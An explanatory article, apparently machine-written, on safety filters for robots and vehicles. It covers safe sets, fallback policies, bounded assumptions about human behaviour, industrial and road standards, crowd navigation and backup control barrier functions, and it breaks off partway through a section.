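# Safety filters that keep a system inside a safe set under assumed human behaviour

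## What a safety filter is and what it promises

A safety filter checks each action a robot, vehicle or AI system is about to take, and replaces any that could make a failure unavoidable. It sits between the machine and its ordinary controller, which continues to pursue the task and may be a neural network, a conventional program or a human driver. If the system starts in a suitable state and the people around it behave within stated limits, engineers can prove that the failure never happens, without having to prove anything about the controller.

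A car approaching the tail of a traffic jam has to brake while it still has room to stop. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works through a case of this kind, with brakes that can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second every second. With such brakes, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it needs 40 metres. At that speed, a car 50 metres from the last bumper can still stop in time, but at 30 metres full braking only reduces the speed of the impact to 10 metres per second. Unless the car can steer round the queue, the crash became unavoidable when it came closer than 40 metres without braking.

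A check that only detects crashes would pass the car at 30 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, and so long before any fault detector could detect a problem. A useful definition of safety must therefore treat states that lead unavoidably to failure as unsafe, along with the failures themselves.

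### States, failures and safe sets

The *state* of a system, written *x*, consists of the quantities that suffice to predict what it can do next. For the car these are its distance from the queue and its speed. The controller chooses an action *u*. Everything else that affects the next state goes into a third variable, *d*, the disturbance: wind, worn motors, errors in the model, and the actions of other people. The *dynamics* are the rule that combines the three,

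x' = f(x, u, d),

where x' is the state one time step later. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action from the current state.

The remaining definitions follow *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings together the vocabularies of several research communities. The *failure set* F contains the states the system must never reach, such as a collision. A set of states Ω is a *controlled invariant set* if some policy π can keep the system from ever leaving it, meaning that f(x, π(x), d) lies in Ω for every x in Ω and every disturbance d that the analysis allows. A *safe set* is a controlled invariant set that contains no state in F.

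For the car, the set can be all states in which the distance to the queue is at least *v*²/10, and the policy can be full braking. Each metre the car travels under full braking reduces both its distance to the queue and its remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the margin between them stays constant. The car therefore cannot leave the set under this policy, and no state in the set is a collision.

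Designers want safety for all time, since a mission usually lasts longer than a controller can plan or predict, but they can't simulate infinitely many steps. Invariance reduces the problem to checking that, from every state in Ω, the policy keeps the system in Ω for one step, whatever the disturbance. If this holds, a system that starts in Ω is still in Ω after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

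Finding some safe set is easy. A robot that remains still in an empty spot is in one. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead, which was safe but of little use. Designers therefore care about the *maximal safe set*, Ω*, which contains every state from which failure can be avoided forever under the stated assumptions. There is only one such set because the union of two safe sets is also safe, since from each state the system can follow the policy of a set that contains it. Some states, like that of the car at 30 metres, are outside Ω* but are not yet failures. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call them inevitable collision states and give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

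The size of Ω* depends on which behaviours the analysis allows for *d*. Allowing people more actions can shrink the set but never enlarge it, since a state that is safe against a few behaviours may not be safe against more.

### The three parts of a filter

Hsu and colleagues find the same three parts in every filter they review. The *fallback policy* is what the filter can always resort to, such as full braking. The *safety monitor* tests whether the fallback would still work after the action the controller proposes. If the test fails, the *intervention* either switches to the fallback or looks for a safe action close to the proposed one.

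The monitor may pass an action only if the current state is not a failure and the fallback can keep the system safe starting from every next state that an allowed disturbance could produce. It may reject actions that would have been harmless, which only reduces performance.

Hess and colleagues simulate a vehicle 8 metres from an obstacle, moving at 6 metres per second under a controller that never brakes. At that speed the vehicle needs 3.6 metres to stop. A switching filter lets it roll for 4.4 metres, then brakes as hard as the limit allows and stops it just short of the obstacle. The simulation treats time as nearly continuous, so the filter can wait until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set. A filter that acts at fixed intervals has to test the state the proposed action would lead to, because the vehicle may have left the safe set by the next check.

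The filter passes an action only if the fallback will still work afterwards. The fallback is therefore available again at the next step, whatever the controller then proposes, so the system stays protected at every later step. A filter may run for years without using its fallback, but it must always keep the fallback available.

Several fields arrived at this idea separately. At the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit games, in which one player tries to catch another. Worst-case safety analysis has the same form, with the disturbance as the pursuer and the controller as the evader. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which states allow a system to respect its constraints indefinitely, and its "viability kernel" is the maximal safe set. Aerospace engineers developed run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex,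 unverified one. Hobbs and colleagues remark that people have kept reinventing it, under names that include active safety, sandboxing and emergency braking. Computer scientists reached the idea through program verification. Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 to attach a "shield" to a system to enforce its specification as it runs, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the shield to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The bibliography of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes work on shields for several agents at once and for systems that observe only part of their state.

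### Why safety and the task can be designed apart

The *task policy* pursues the goal, and the filter checks its actions. A designer can build the filter without knowing the task, and nobody has to prove that the task policy is safe. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying the filter gets no harder as the task policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the task policy.

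Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the separation need not reduce performance. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the maximal safe set. If a learner trains with such a filter as part of its environment, it can still follow every safe policy, because the filter never alters a safe action, and the filter makes every other policy safe. The learner is therefore choosing among exactly the safe policies, so the best performance it can reach equals that of the best policy that never fails.

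The conditions are strict. Training must start inside the maximal safe set, the dynamics and rewards must not change over time, and a perfect filter must exist and be available. Exact methods for computing such a filter are impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. The experiments by Oh and colleagues involved more than 40 observed quantities, so they learned approximate filters for a simulated wheeled robot, which had to either reach a goal among four pillars or circle at speed inside a square wall. One filter simulated the fallback after each proposed action and checked that the robot could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. A second filter relied on a learned estimate of safety without simulation and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two comparison methods without a filter. With either filter, the robot's final performance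 was at least as good as with those methods. Only the robot moved in these simulations, so the results support the claim about performance but do not show how the filters work around people.

The theorem also assumes that the policy trains with the filter in place. If a designer adds the filter only after training, the system is just as safe, but the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, which makes the machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same division. The task policy's reward contains no safety term, a separate module learns the filter, and the task policy adapts to the filter's interventions because it trains with them. If the filter's safe set is smaller than the maximal one, the task policy also loses whatever it could have done in the states left out.

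### For every allowed behaviour, or with a stated probability

For a *robust* guarantee, the designer specifies a bounded set of values that the disturbance *d* may take and proves that no sequence of them can cause a failure. For a *probabilistic* guarantee, the designer assumes a distribution over disturbances and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never enters F. The two guarantees are equivalent if δ is zero and the distribution gives weight to everything in the bounded set. If δ is greater than zero, failures can happen even when every modelling assumption is correct.

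Many probabilistic methods limit the chance of failure at each step or over a fixed number of steps, but a limit that sounds small can still allow frequent failures. A system that makes ten decisions a second, with an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure at each, fails on average after a million steps, or about 28 hours. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A limit on expected cost, common in reinforcement learning, is weaker still because it caps only the average amount of violation. Oh and colleagues object that it permits rare catastrophes on individual runs as long as the average stays low.

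Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are warier of them for cars, because dangerous events on the road are often improbable and a statistical assessment can miss them. Probabilistic guarantees are harder to give when people are involved, because they require estimating a distribution over human behaviour. A robust guarantee needs only a limit on that behaviour, but a limit wide enough to be credible can leave the robot unable to move.

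A proof of this kind establishes the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failure. Critics sometimes object that such proofs aim at absolute safety, which no machine can have, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misreading. Engineers call the set of conditions the operational design domain. For a car, it may include the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. A filter does not show that these conditions hold. Hess and colleagues state that identifying the hazards and validating the domain are separate jobs that must come first.

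### The two places a person can occupy

In this scheme, a person can be another agent, whose actions are part of *d*, or the operator, whose commands the filter checks. The guarantee applies very differently in the two cases.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this rescue, a clear example of a filter on an operator. Because the guarantee holds for every task policy, it does not depend on how well the pilot flies or whether the pilot is awake. It does depend on the filter being on, and pilots can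 interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped to win pilots' trust.

Other agents are harder to handle because the filter cannot correct their actions. A pedestrian's next step or another driver's braking is a value of *d*, and the proof needs a limit on it. The *allowed human actions* are those the analysis assumes a person may take in a given state.

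Both roles appear in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), in which 83 people drove in a racing simulator with other cars on the track, some with a filter on their steering and pedals and some without. Drivers with the researchers' new filter left the track significantly less often than drivers without one. They also collided less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the collision result is partly due to their decision not to model opponents as adversaries. They made that choice because an opponent free to swerve into the driver's car at any moment would rule out racing side by side, and therefore all overtaking. As a result, the filter had no worst-case protection against the other cars. Because it was a learned approximation, it also came with no proof that it would keep the car on the track.

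With both roles in place, the promise of a robust filter takes this form:

*For every starting state in the safe set Ω, every task policy, and every human policy in a stated class, the system never enters the failure set F.*

The guarantee covers every human behaviour that uses only allowed actions. The person may be clumsy, act at random, or study the filter and try to defeat it. The general theorem behind this guarantee is proved by induction over time steps. The guarantee does not cover starting states outside the safe set Ω or what happens after someone takes an action that the analysis ruled out. It also does not ensure that the robot will finish its task.

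### A robot and a person on a line

A small example makes it possible to follow each stage of the work by hand. A robot moves along a line of cells towards a person. The state is a pair (g, s), where g is the gap between them in cells and s is the robot's speed, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per turn. Each turn goes as follows:

- The robot picks a new speed s' between 0 and 3 that differs from s by at most one.
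- The person steps h cells towards the robot.
- The gap shrinks by both movements, so that g' = g − s' − h.

Failure means that the gap is below 1 while the robot is moving (g' < 1 and s' > 0). It is not a failure if the person walks up to a stationary robot and touches it. In the general notation, x is the pair (g, s), the action u is the new speed s', and the disturbance d is the number of steps h. The robot chooses first, so the filter must select a speed that is safe for every h the person may then pick.

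Suppose the gap is 7 and the speed is 2. The robot keeps its speed and the person takes one step, which leaves a gap of 4. The best the robot can now do is slow to speed 1, which leaves a gap of 3 − h, where h is the number of steps the person takes in that turn. If the person can take at most two steps in a turn, the gap is still at least 1, and the robot stops on the next turn without a failure. If the person can take three, the gap may fall to 0 while the robot is still moving. Whether the robot can guarantee safety from a gap of 4 at speed 2 therefore depends on how many steps the person is assumed to be able to take in a turn.

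## Stating what people are assumed to do

A designer states the assumption about people as a set H(x) of the actions a person is assumed to choose from in state x. For the robot and the person on a line, H(x) might be {0, 1, 2}, the number of steps the person can take towards the robot in one turn. Adding 3 to that set makes a gap of 4 at speed 2 unsafe.

The set can vary with the state. A driver at 20 metres per second can brake, but one who has already stopped cannot slow down any further. A pedestrian behind a fence cannot step into the road. If the state records whether a person is looking at the robot, the designer can allow fewer actions to someone who is. Leaving aside wind and other disturbances, the person's action h takes the place of d in the dynamics, and a policy π keeps the system inside a safe set Ω if

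f(x, π(x), h) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω and every h in H(x).

Researchers often say such a guarantee holds against worst-case human behaviour, meaning the worst action in H(x). *SHARP* (2021), a method for planning a robot's movements around people, defines its safe set this way.

### Why the set needs a limit

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway often has other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one beside it moves towards it at 2 metres per second from one metre away, they collide in half a second, and the car has no room to avoid it. If H(x) includes steering into the car on purpose, no policy can prevent the collision, so the state lies outside the maximal safe set even though nothing has gone wrong. Much of ordinary driving consists of states like this, so a filter that guarded against such attacks would have to keep the car out of traffic.

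Stopping would not help either, since another driver can hit a parked car. The designer can respond by removing actions from H(x) or outcomes from the failure set. In the example on the line, the failure set excludes a person walking into a stationary robot.

Allowing people more actions can never enlarge the maximal safe set. To prove this, let H be one assumption and H⁺ a wider one, so that H(x) ⊆ H⁺(x) in every state x, and let Ω and Ω⁺ be their maximal safe sets.

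1. Some policy keeps the system in Ω⁺ for every human action in H⁺(x), and therefore for every action in H(x).
2. So Ω⁺ is also a safe set under H, and since Ω contains every such set, Ω⁺ ⊆ Ω.

The same reasoning applies to the robot's actions. An action that is safe under the wider assumption is also safe under the narrower one, so widening the assumption can only add to the actions that a perfect filter overrides. Sometimes it adds none. For example, allowing the person on the line to step backwards changes nothing, because a larger gap is never worse for the robot. The result depends on the most dangerous human action the assumption allows, which in this example is taking the largest number of steps towards the robot.

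### How much room a faster person costs

The cost is easy to calculate for a robot driving straight at someone who is walking towards it. The robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a rate b. It travels v·t before the brakes act and v²/2b while they do, and it comes to rest after t + v/b seconds. A person approaching at speed w covers w(t + v/b) in that time. To stop before they meet, the robot therefore needs a clearance of at least

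v·t + v²/2b + w(t + v/b).

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, stops in 0.35 metres and 0.6 seconds. The rest of the clearance depends on the assumption about the person:

| Assumed approach speed | Clearance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 0.35 m |
| 1.6 m/s (walking) | 1.31 m |
| 5 m/s (running) | 3.35 m |

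With only 1.31 metres available, a robot that has to allow for runners must slow to about 0.3 metres per second.

### Physical limits and fixed bounds

The widest assumption is that people may do anything. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model with a large enough disturbance set can fit any recorded behaviour. In their extreme example, the disturbance alone determines the next state. Such a model cannot be used to prove that a filter keeps the system safe.

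The next most cautious assumption is that people may do anything within physical limits. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where the analysis limits each aircraft's thrust and its angle to the airflow. Such limits hold whether the other pilot is attentive, confused or hostile, and they work well where there is plenty of space. On the road, where there is less space, the problem of the boxed-in car returns. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that designers without good models of people have usually chosen "rigidly pessimistic" assumptions, and that the resulting machines are often too cautious even in ordinary encounters.

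Factory engineers use a tighter bound. The international standard ISO 13855 specifies how far from a dangerous machine they must place a light curtain or similar sensor, so that the machine stops before anyone reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

S = K·T + D_DS + Z.

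K is the speed of approach, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a hand or arm. T is the total time the machine needs to respond and stop, and engineers who measure it use the longest of ten measurements. D_DS allows for a person reaching past the sensor, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Slovenian edition of the standard, lists a calculation for mobile machines among the main changes since 2010. This calculation adds the distance the machine travels while stopping. For the robot above, K·T is 0.96 metres and the robot travels 0.35 metres while stopping, which gives the same 1.31 metres as before. The engineer then adds the two allowances.

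A speed of 1.6 metres per second is a brisk walk, well below how fast people can move. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes in its description of the 2010 edition that the values do not cover running, jumping or falling. An employer can train workers and forbid running, so the bound is easier to defend in a factory than on a street. A review of measured pedestrian speeds (IEEE, 2022) lists an average of 1.5 metres per second at one type of crossing, but maximums of 4.6 and 12.4 metres per second for people crossing roads where they should not. The highest figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters, and a robot would need 7.79 metres of clearance to allow for it.

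Standards for industrial robots also offer a way to depend less on such a bound. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the revised second part of ISO 10218, covers robot cells and includes requirements on minimum distances and on robots that work alongside people. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, it now incorporates an earlier standard on collaborative robots. That earlier standard includes speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person comes closer, so the designer needs to know how fast people approach. Another method limits the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure anyone. This removes harmless touches from the failure set, so the robot can work within arm's reach of a person.

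### What the road standards require

Hsu and colleagues expect that deciding which assumptions about people are acceptable will become a priority for regulators. The main attempt so far to standardise these assumptions for automated driving systems on public roads is IEEE 2846-2022. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. These concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's overview of the draft defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

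In the draft, a car following another vehicle must allow for that vehicle braking at up to some maximum rate. If there is also a vehicle behind the car, the developer considers how hard that vehicle may accelerate, how long its driver may take to respond, and the minimum rate at which it will then brake. For a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road, the bounds cover speed, change of direction and response time. The scenarios include junctions where a building or a parked bus hides other road users.

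The draft gives these bounds as symbols rather than numbers, and as of early 2022 IEEE had found only two regulatory precedents for setting their values. German rules let an automated car assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that threshold applies to the automated car's own braking, so it is only indirect evidence of how hard other vehicles may brake.

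At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 10 needs 20. A follower that can only brake at 5 must therefore keep 20 metres further back if it assumes that the leader can brake at 10 rather than 5.

The standard's 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, still requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions for a set of scenarios and still excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope, according to IEEE's working group. In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice for applying the assumptions. It gives guidance on deciding which scenarios and road users are relevant, finding values or ranges for the bounds, updating them as a scenario unfolds, and validating them against a performance target.

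Developers still choose the values and have to justify them. The working group states that following these documents does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, and the 2022 overview says that the standard's verification methods set no pass or fail criteria for a scenario. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the standard with different bounds, and one manufacturer's filter may reject actions that the other's accepts. Comparing their guarantees requires knowing both sets of bounds.

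### Rules, cooperation and prediction

Fixed bounds on speed and acceleration are still too wide for much everyday driving. On a two-lane road, oncoming cars pass within a couple of metres of each other, and either driver could physically swerve across the line. To make such a road usable, the designer has to assume that drivers normally stay in their lane.

Hsu and colleagues review methods that use traffic rules to narrow down where other vehicles could go, including vehicles hidden from view. Drivers already know the rules, and courts use them to decide who was at fault. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, is also based on the idea that each driver has duties towards the others. But people break traffic rules often enough that IEEE's scenarios include pedestrians and drivers who ignore signals. A designer can rely on some rules and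 not others, for instance by assuming that oncoming cars stay in their lane but not that every driver stops at a red light.

Another option is to assume that people will try to avoid a crash. The method in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) assumes that a human driver will brake at least slightly to avoid an accident, and lets the human go first if slight braking would not be enough. The IEEE lower bound on how hard a following driver will brake is a similar assumption. These assumptions rely on self-interest, so they are plausible even for people who ignore the rules, but they fail when a driver has not seen the danger.

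A designer can also use a model that predicts the bound from the situation, such as two steps for a person strolling and three for a person running. Designers have built such models by hand, derived them from assumptions about how people plan, or fitted them to data. In ordinary encounters, this gives the robot more freedom than a single bound wide enough for everybody. However, according to Hsu and colleagues, the filter can usually no longer guarantee safety for all time unless the designer makes further assumptions about people.

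Raising the bound on a person's movement shrinks the safe set, which can leave the robot outside it even if the person never exceeded the earlier bound. Suppose the robot on the line is at speed 2 with a gap of 8, and the model predicts at most two steps per turn. The filter lets the robot keep its speed because the gap will then be at least 4, which is safe under that bound. The person takes two steps, and the model then raises its bound to three. From a gap of 4 at speed 2, the robot is no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

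The guarantee still holds if the bound can only tighten, or if the designer makes the current bound part of the state and proves safety for every way it might change. In the second case, the filter has to prepare for wider bounds before the model predicts them, which removes some of the freedom that prediction was meant to provide. Bajcsy and Fisac see an open problem in building "appropriate pessimism" into models learned from data, so that the guarantee is robust without making the machine too cautious.

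### Single actions and whole policies

The set H(x) limits each action separately, so it allows a human policy that reverses its decision at every step. If a pedestrian at the kerb may walk or wait, the analysis must also cover one who steps out, steps back and steps out again, each time at the worst moment for the car. A designer who finds this implausible can instead assume something about the whole policy, for example that a pedestrian who has started to cross will keep going.

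The guarantee then covers a class of human policies. The trade-off still holds, since having to handle more policies cannot make the robot safer. But the designer can no longer check safety one step at a time, because what the person may do next depends on their earlier actions, which the state does not include.

Adding the missing information to the state often solves this. Suppose the person on the line can take three steps in only one turn and at most two in any other. The designer adds a variable that records whether the person has already made the long move. H(x) is then {0, 1, 2, 3} before the long move and {0, 1, 2} after it, so the assumption is again about single actions. A gap of 4 at speed 2 is safe if the person has made the long move and unsafe if not. The larger state makes the safe set harder to compute.

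The assumption that another driver will *eventually* let the robot merge sets no deadline, so no amount of waiting shows that the driver has broken it, and the robot can never count on a gap opening by a given moment. Such an assumption may help prove that the robot finishes its journey, but not that it can avoid a collision at the end of the merging lane.

People also react to what the robot does. If they can see its action before choosing their own, the allowed set may depend on that action as well as on the state. A planner that leaves out these reactions can get stuck in a crowd.

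### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, which affects robots that have to cross a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists. Freezing and swerving can themselves be dangerous. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a run in which the robot moved so far aside for people that it hit a wall.

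A filter with worst-case bounds has a similar difficulty. At 1 metre per second, the robot in the clearance example comes to rest 0.35 metres ahead after 0.6 seconds. Anyone within 0.96 metres of that point could walk there in the same time. A circle of that radius covers 2.9 square metres, so in a crowd of one person per square metre it contains about three people on average. The filter would therefore hardly ever let the robot travel at that speed. At 0.2 metres per second, the circle covers only a third of a square metre and the robot could move, but only because walking into a stationary robot does not count as a failure.

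Many planners predicted each person's path separately and then looked for a route that avoided all of them. The further ahead such a planner looks, the less certain each prediction becomes, until the places where people might be fill the room. Other researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more accurate. Trautman and Krause argued that this could not solve the problem. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, present the argument as a lower bound on the cost J of a robot's path, which counts its length and penalties for collisions:

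E[ min J(robot's path | everyone's actual movements) ].

This is the average cost for a planner that knows the future and picks the best path each time, so a planner that has to guess cannot do better. In a dense crowd, even this cost can be too high. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, they leave no gap for it to pass through, even if it knows exactly where they will walk.

It is a mistake to treat people's paths as fixed whatever the robot does, because pedestrians make room for each other. In one recording Trautman shows, a group walking abreast spreads out to let through someone coming the other way. Trautman and Krause call this *joint collision avoidance* and propose including it in the model.

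It would be simplest to assume that people always give way to the path the robot chooses. Trautman rejects this because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which would make it overaggressive and potentially dangerous. The model instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and assigns a probability to every combination of paths:

p(y_R, y₁, …, y_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(y_R, y₁, …, y_n) · ∏ p(y_i | z_i).

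y_R is the robot's path, y₁ to y_n are the people's paths, and z is the observations so far. The product on the right multiplies the separate predictions for each person and the robot, and Z scales the total probability to one. The term ψ represents the cooperation through a factor 1 − α·exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for every pair at every time step, where d is the distance between the two and ℓ sets how close is too close. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place and nearly 1 if they are far apart. This makes combinations in which people collide very improbable, and the most likely combinations are those in which everyone changes their path a little.

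The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination and recalculates as new observations arrive. If someone does not make room, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around that person.

Trautman tested the approach in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours, over 488 runs with several planners and human operators. A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. Trautman and Patel report that 63% of 126 runs were unsafe with a planner that ignored cooperation, compared with 19% of 108 runs with the cooperative planner. A larger share of the cooperative planner's runs took place in thin crowds, which lowers its overall unsafe rate. It also did better in crowds of similar density, except in the densest crowds, where all five of its runs were unsafe.

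These results support the claim that a robot in a crowd needs a model of cooperation, but one in five runs was unsafe, so the model is far from guaranteeing safety. It makes it improbable that a person will walk straight into the robot but does not rule it out, so it does not define a set of allowed actions for a robust proof. *Frozone* (2020) instead tries to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely above a certain density unless people cooperate. To use cooperation in a robust safety filter, a designer has to specify the least that every person will do to avoid a collision, such as braking slightly, and exclude anything less from H(x).

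## Choosing the fallback that the filter relies on

After stating what people may do, the designer chooses a fallback for the machine to use if its task policy proposes something dangerous. The filter passes an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If the fallback works from only a few states, the filter blocks many actions, even if the machine never has to use the fallback.

The car approaching the traffic jam at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A designer who wants a gentler ride might choose a fallback that brakes at 2.5. The car then needs 80 metres, and the filter has to start braking at that distance, even if the task policy would have braked hard at 50 metres and stopped in time. Hsu and colleagues note that a small terminal safe set also leads to more interventions, because it is harder to reach.

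A strong fallback can still be unsuited to the manoeuvre. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute much of these filters' caution to judging an action by whether the fallback would work, when carrying on might also be safe. A car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane road may be able to finish safely, while braking beside the lorry would leave the car facing oncoming traffic. If braking is the only fallback, the filter never lets the car pull out. The designer can add a second fallback, which completes the overtaking, and have the filter allow any action after which at least one of the two would work. The safety guarantee still holds because the union of two safe sets is also safe.

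### Three design steps

Designing a fallback takes three steps:

1. Choose a terminal safe set, a small set of states in which the machine can easily remain safe whatever people do within H(x).
2. Choose a policy that brings the machine there and keeps it there.
3. Find the states from which this policy arrives without a failure on the way, against every allowed human action.

For the robot on the line, the terminal set can be all states with speed 0, since contact with a stationary robot is not a failure. The policy reduces the robot's speed by 1 each turn. Suppose the person can take at most two steps per turn, and the robot starts at speed 3 with a gap of 8. On the first turn the robot slows to speed 2, and the gap falls to 4 at worst. On the second it slows to speed 1, and the gap falls to 1 at worst. On the third it stops. From a gap of 7, the same sequence could bring the gap to 0 while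 the robot is still moving. The fallback therefore works from a gap of at least 8 at speed 3, at least 4 at speed 2 and at least 1 at speed 1.

The worst the person can do here is take two steps every turn, so the designer has to check only that sequence. Most systems have no single worst sequence, so the designer instead computes the forward-reachable set under the fallback, which contains every state the system could be in at a later time, given all allowed human actions and disturbances. This whole set must end up inside the terminal set without touching the failure set first. Many filters check this by simulating the fallback while the machine runs.

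The time allowed for the fallback also matters, because it limits the robot's speed. If the fallback had to stop the robot within one turn, the filter could never allow a speed above 1. Two turns would allow speed 2, and three turns would allow speed 3.

### Growing a safe set from a small one

Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, turns these steps into a general construction. Large safe sets are hard to compute, but small ones are easy to find, so the thesis starts with a small terminal set S_b as a "seed of safety" and uses the fallback to enlarge it. Let φ_t(x) be the state that the system reaches after following the fallback from x for t seconds. The enlarged set is

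S_T = { x : φ_t(x) ∉ F for all t from 0 to T, and φ_T(x) ∈ S_b }.

The set S_T contains every state from which the fallback avoids failure for T seconds and ends in the terminal set S_b. If the fallback keeps the system in S_b forever, it also keeps the system in S_T. Suppose the system starts in S_T and follows the fallback for t seconds, where t is less than T. It will be in S_b after the remaining T − t seconds and will stay there for another t seconds. Its current state therefore also leads safely to S_b in T seconds, so that state is in S_T. The designer doesn't need a formula for S_T, because a filter can test whether a state belongs to it by simulating the fallback for T seconds.

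This version of the proof assumes an exact model without disturbances. With people nearby, the condition has to hold for every sequence of actions the assumptions allow them to take. For an industrial robot arm, Gurriet treats every place a worker could have reached by a given time as forbidden at that time. The forbidden region grows the further ahead the filter predicts, so the filter recomputes it as the worker moves. As long as the worker stays within the assumed limits, the region predicted for a given moment can only shrink with each update.

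In simulations of an upside-down pendulum, Gurriet found that a more forceful fallback or a longer horizon T generally produced a larger safe set, but a longer horizon also requires more simulation in every control cycle. Finding the best fallback for a given terminal set and horizon requires solving an optimisation problem at each state, which is usually too slow to do while the machine runs. Gurriet solved the problem in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 states and trained a small neural network to imitate the solutions. With the network as the fallback, the safe set was nearly as large as the optimal one.

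Gurriet also tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over if its motors stop. Its terminal set therefore consisted of nearly upright positions around a fixed point, where a simple controller kept the vehicle balanced, rather than a state with the power off. When the task controller received commands to drive beyond a limit of one metre from that point, the unfiltered vehicle crossed the limit and, after a more aggressive command, fell over. With a filter that simulated one second of the fallback 800 times a second, it stayed upright and within the limit.

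Many researchers now combine this construction with control barrier functions. A control barrier function is non-negative on a safe set, and the controller limits how fast it decreases. Kim and colleagues explain that the filter then uses the fallback only to define the set and never has to execute it. The size of the set still depends on the fallback, and several recent papers try to reduce that dependence. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger terminal set together with a new controller for it. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the construction, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set during operation.

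### When standing still is not safe

A robot at rest seems an obvious terminal set, but a car that stops on a level crossing or just past a blind bend has only made itself an obstacle. Whether rest counts as safe depends on what the designer expects of others. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, separate four properties and prove each one with a computer theorem prover:

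| Property | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never collides | They do not move |
| Passive safety | It is at rest before any contact | A top speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves them room to stop | A top speed V, a longest reaction time τ and a weakest braking rate b_o |
| Passive orientation safety | It is at rest before contact with anything it could see when it chose its path | A top speed V for those in view; those out of view avoid the robot |

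For passive safety, a robot moving at speed v with brakes that slow it at a rate b must keep a distance of more than

v²/2b + V·v/b.

This is the earlier clearance formula without the reaction time. The robot can only make a new decision every ε seconds, and may speed up at a rate A in the meantime. Before it accelerates, it therefore needs a further

(A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

With A = 0, this restores the reaction time, and the robot from the earlier example again needs 1.31 metres around a walking person. The person may change direction at any moment or chase the robot, because the theorem assumes only their top speed. But passive safety allows the robot to stop directly in front of a cyclist who can no longer avoid it. The resulting collision does not count as a violation, because the robot is stationary.

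Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the distance the other party needs to react and stop:

V·τ + V²/2b_o.

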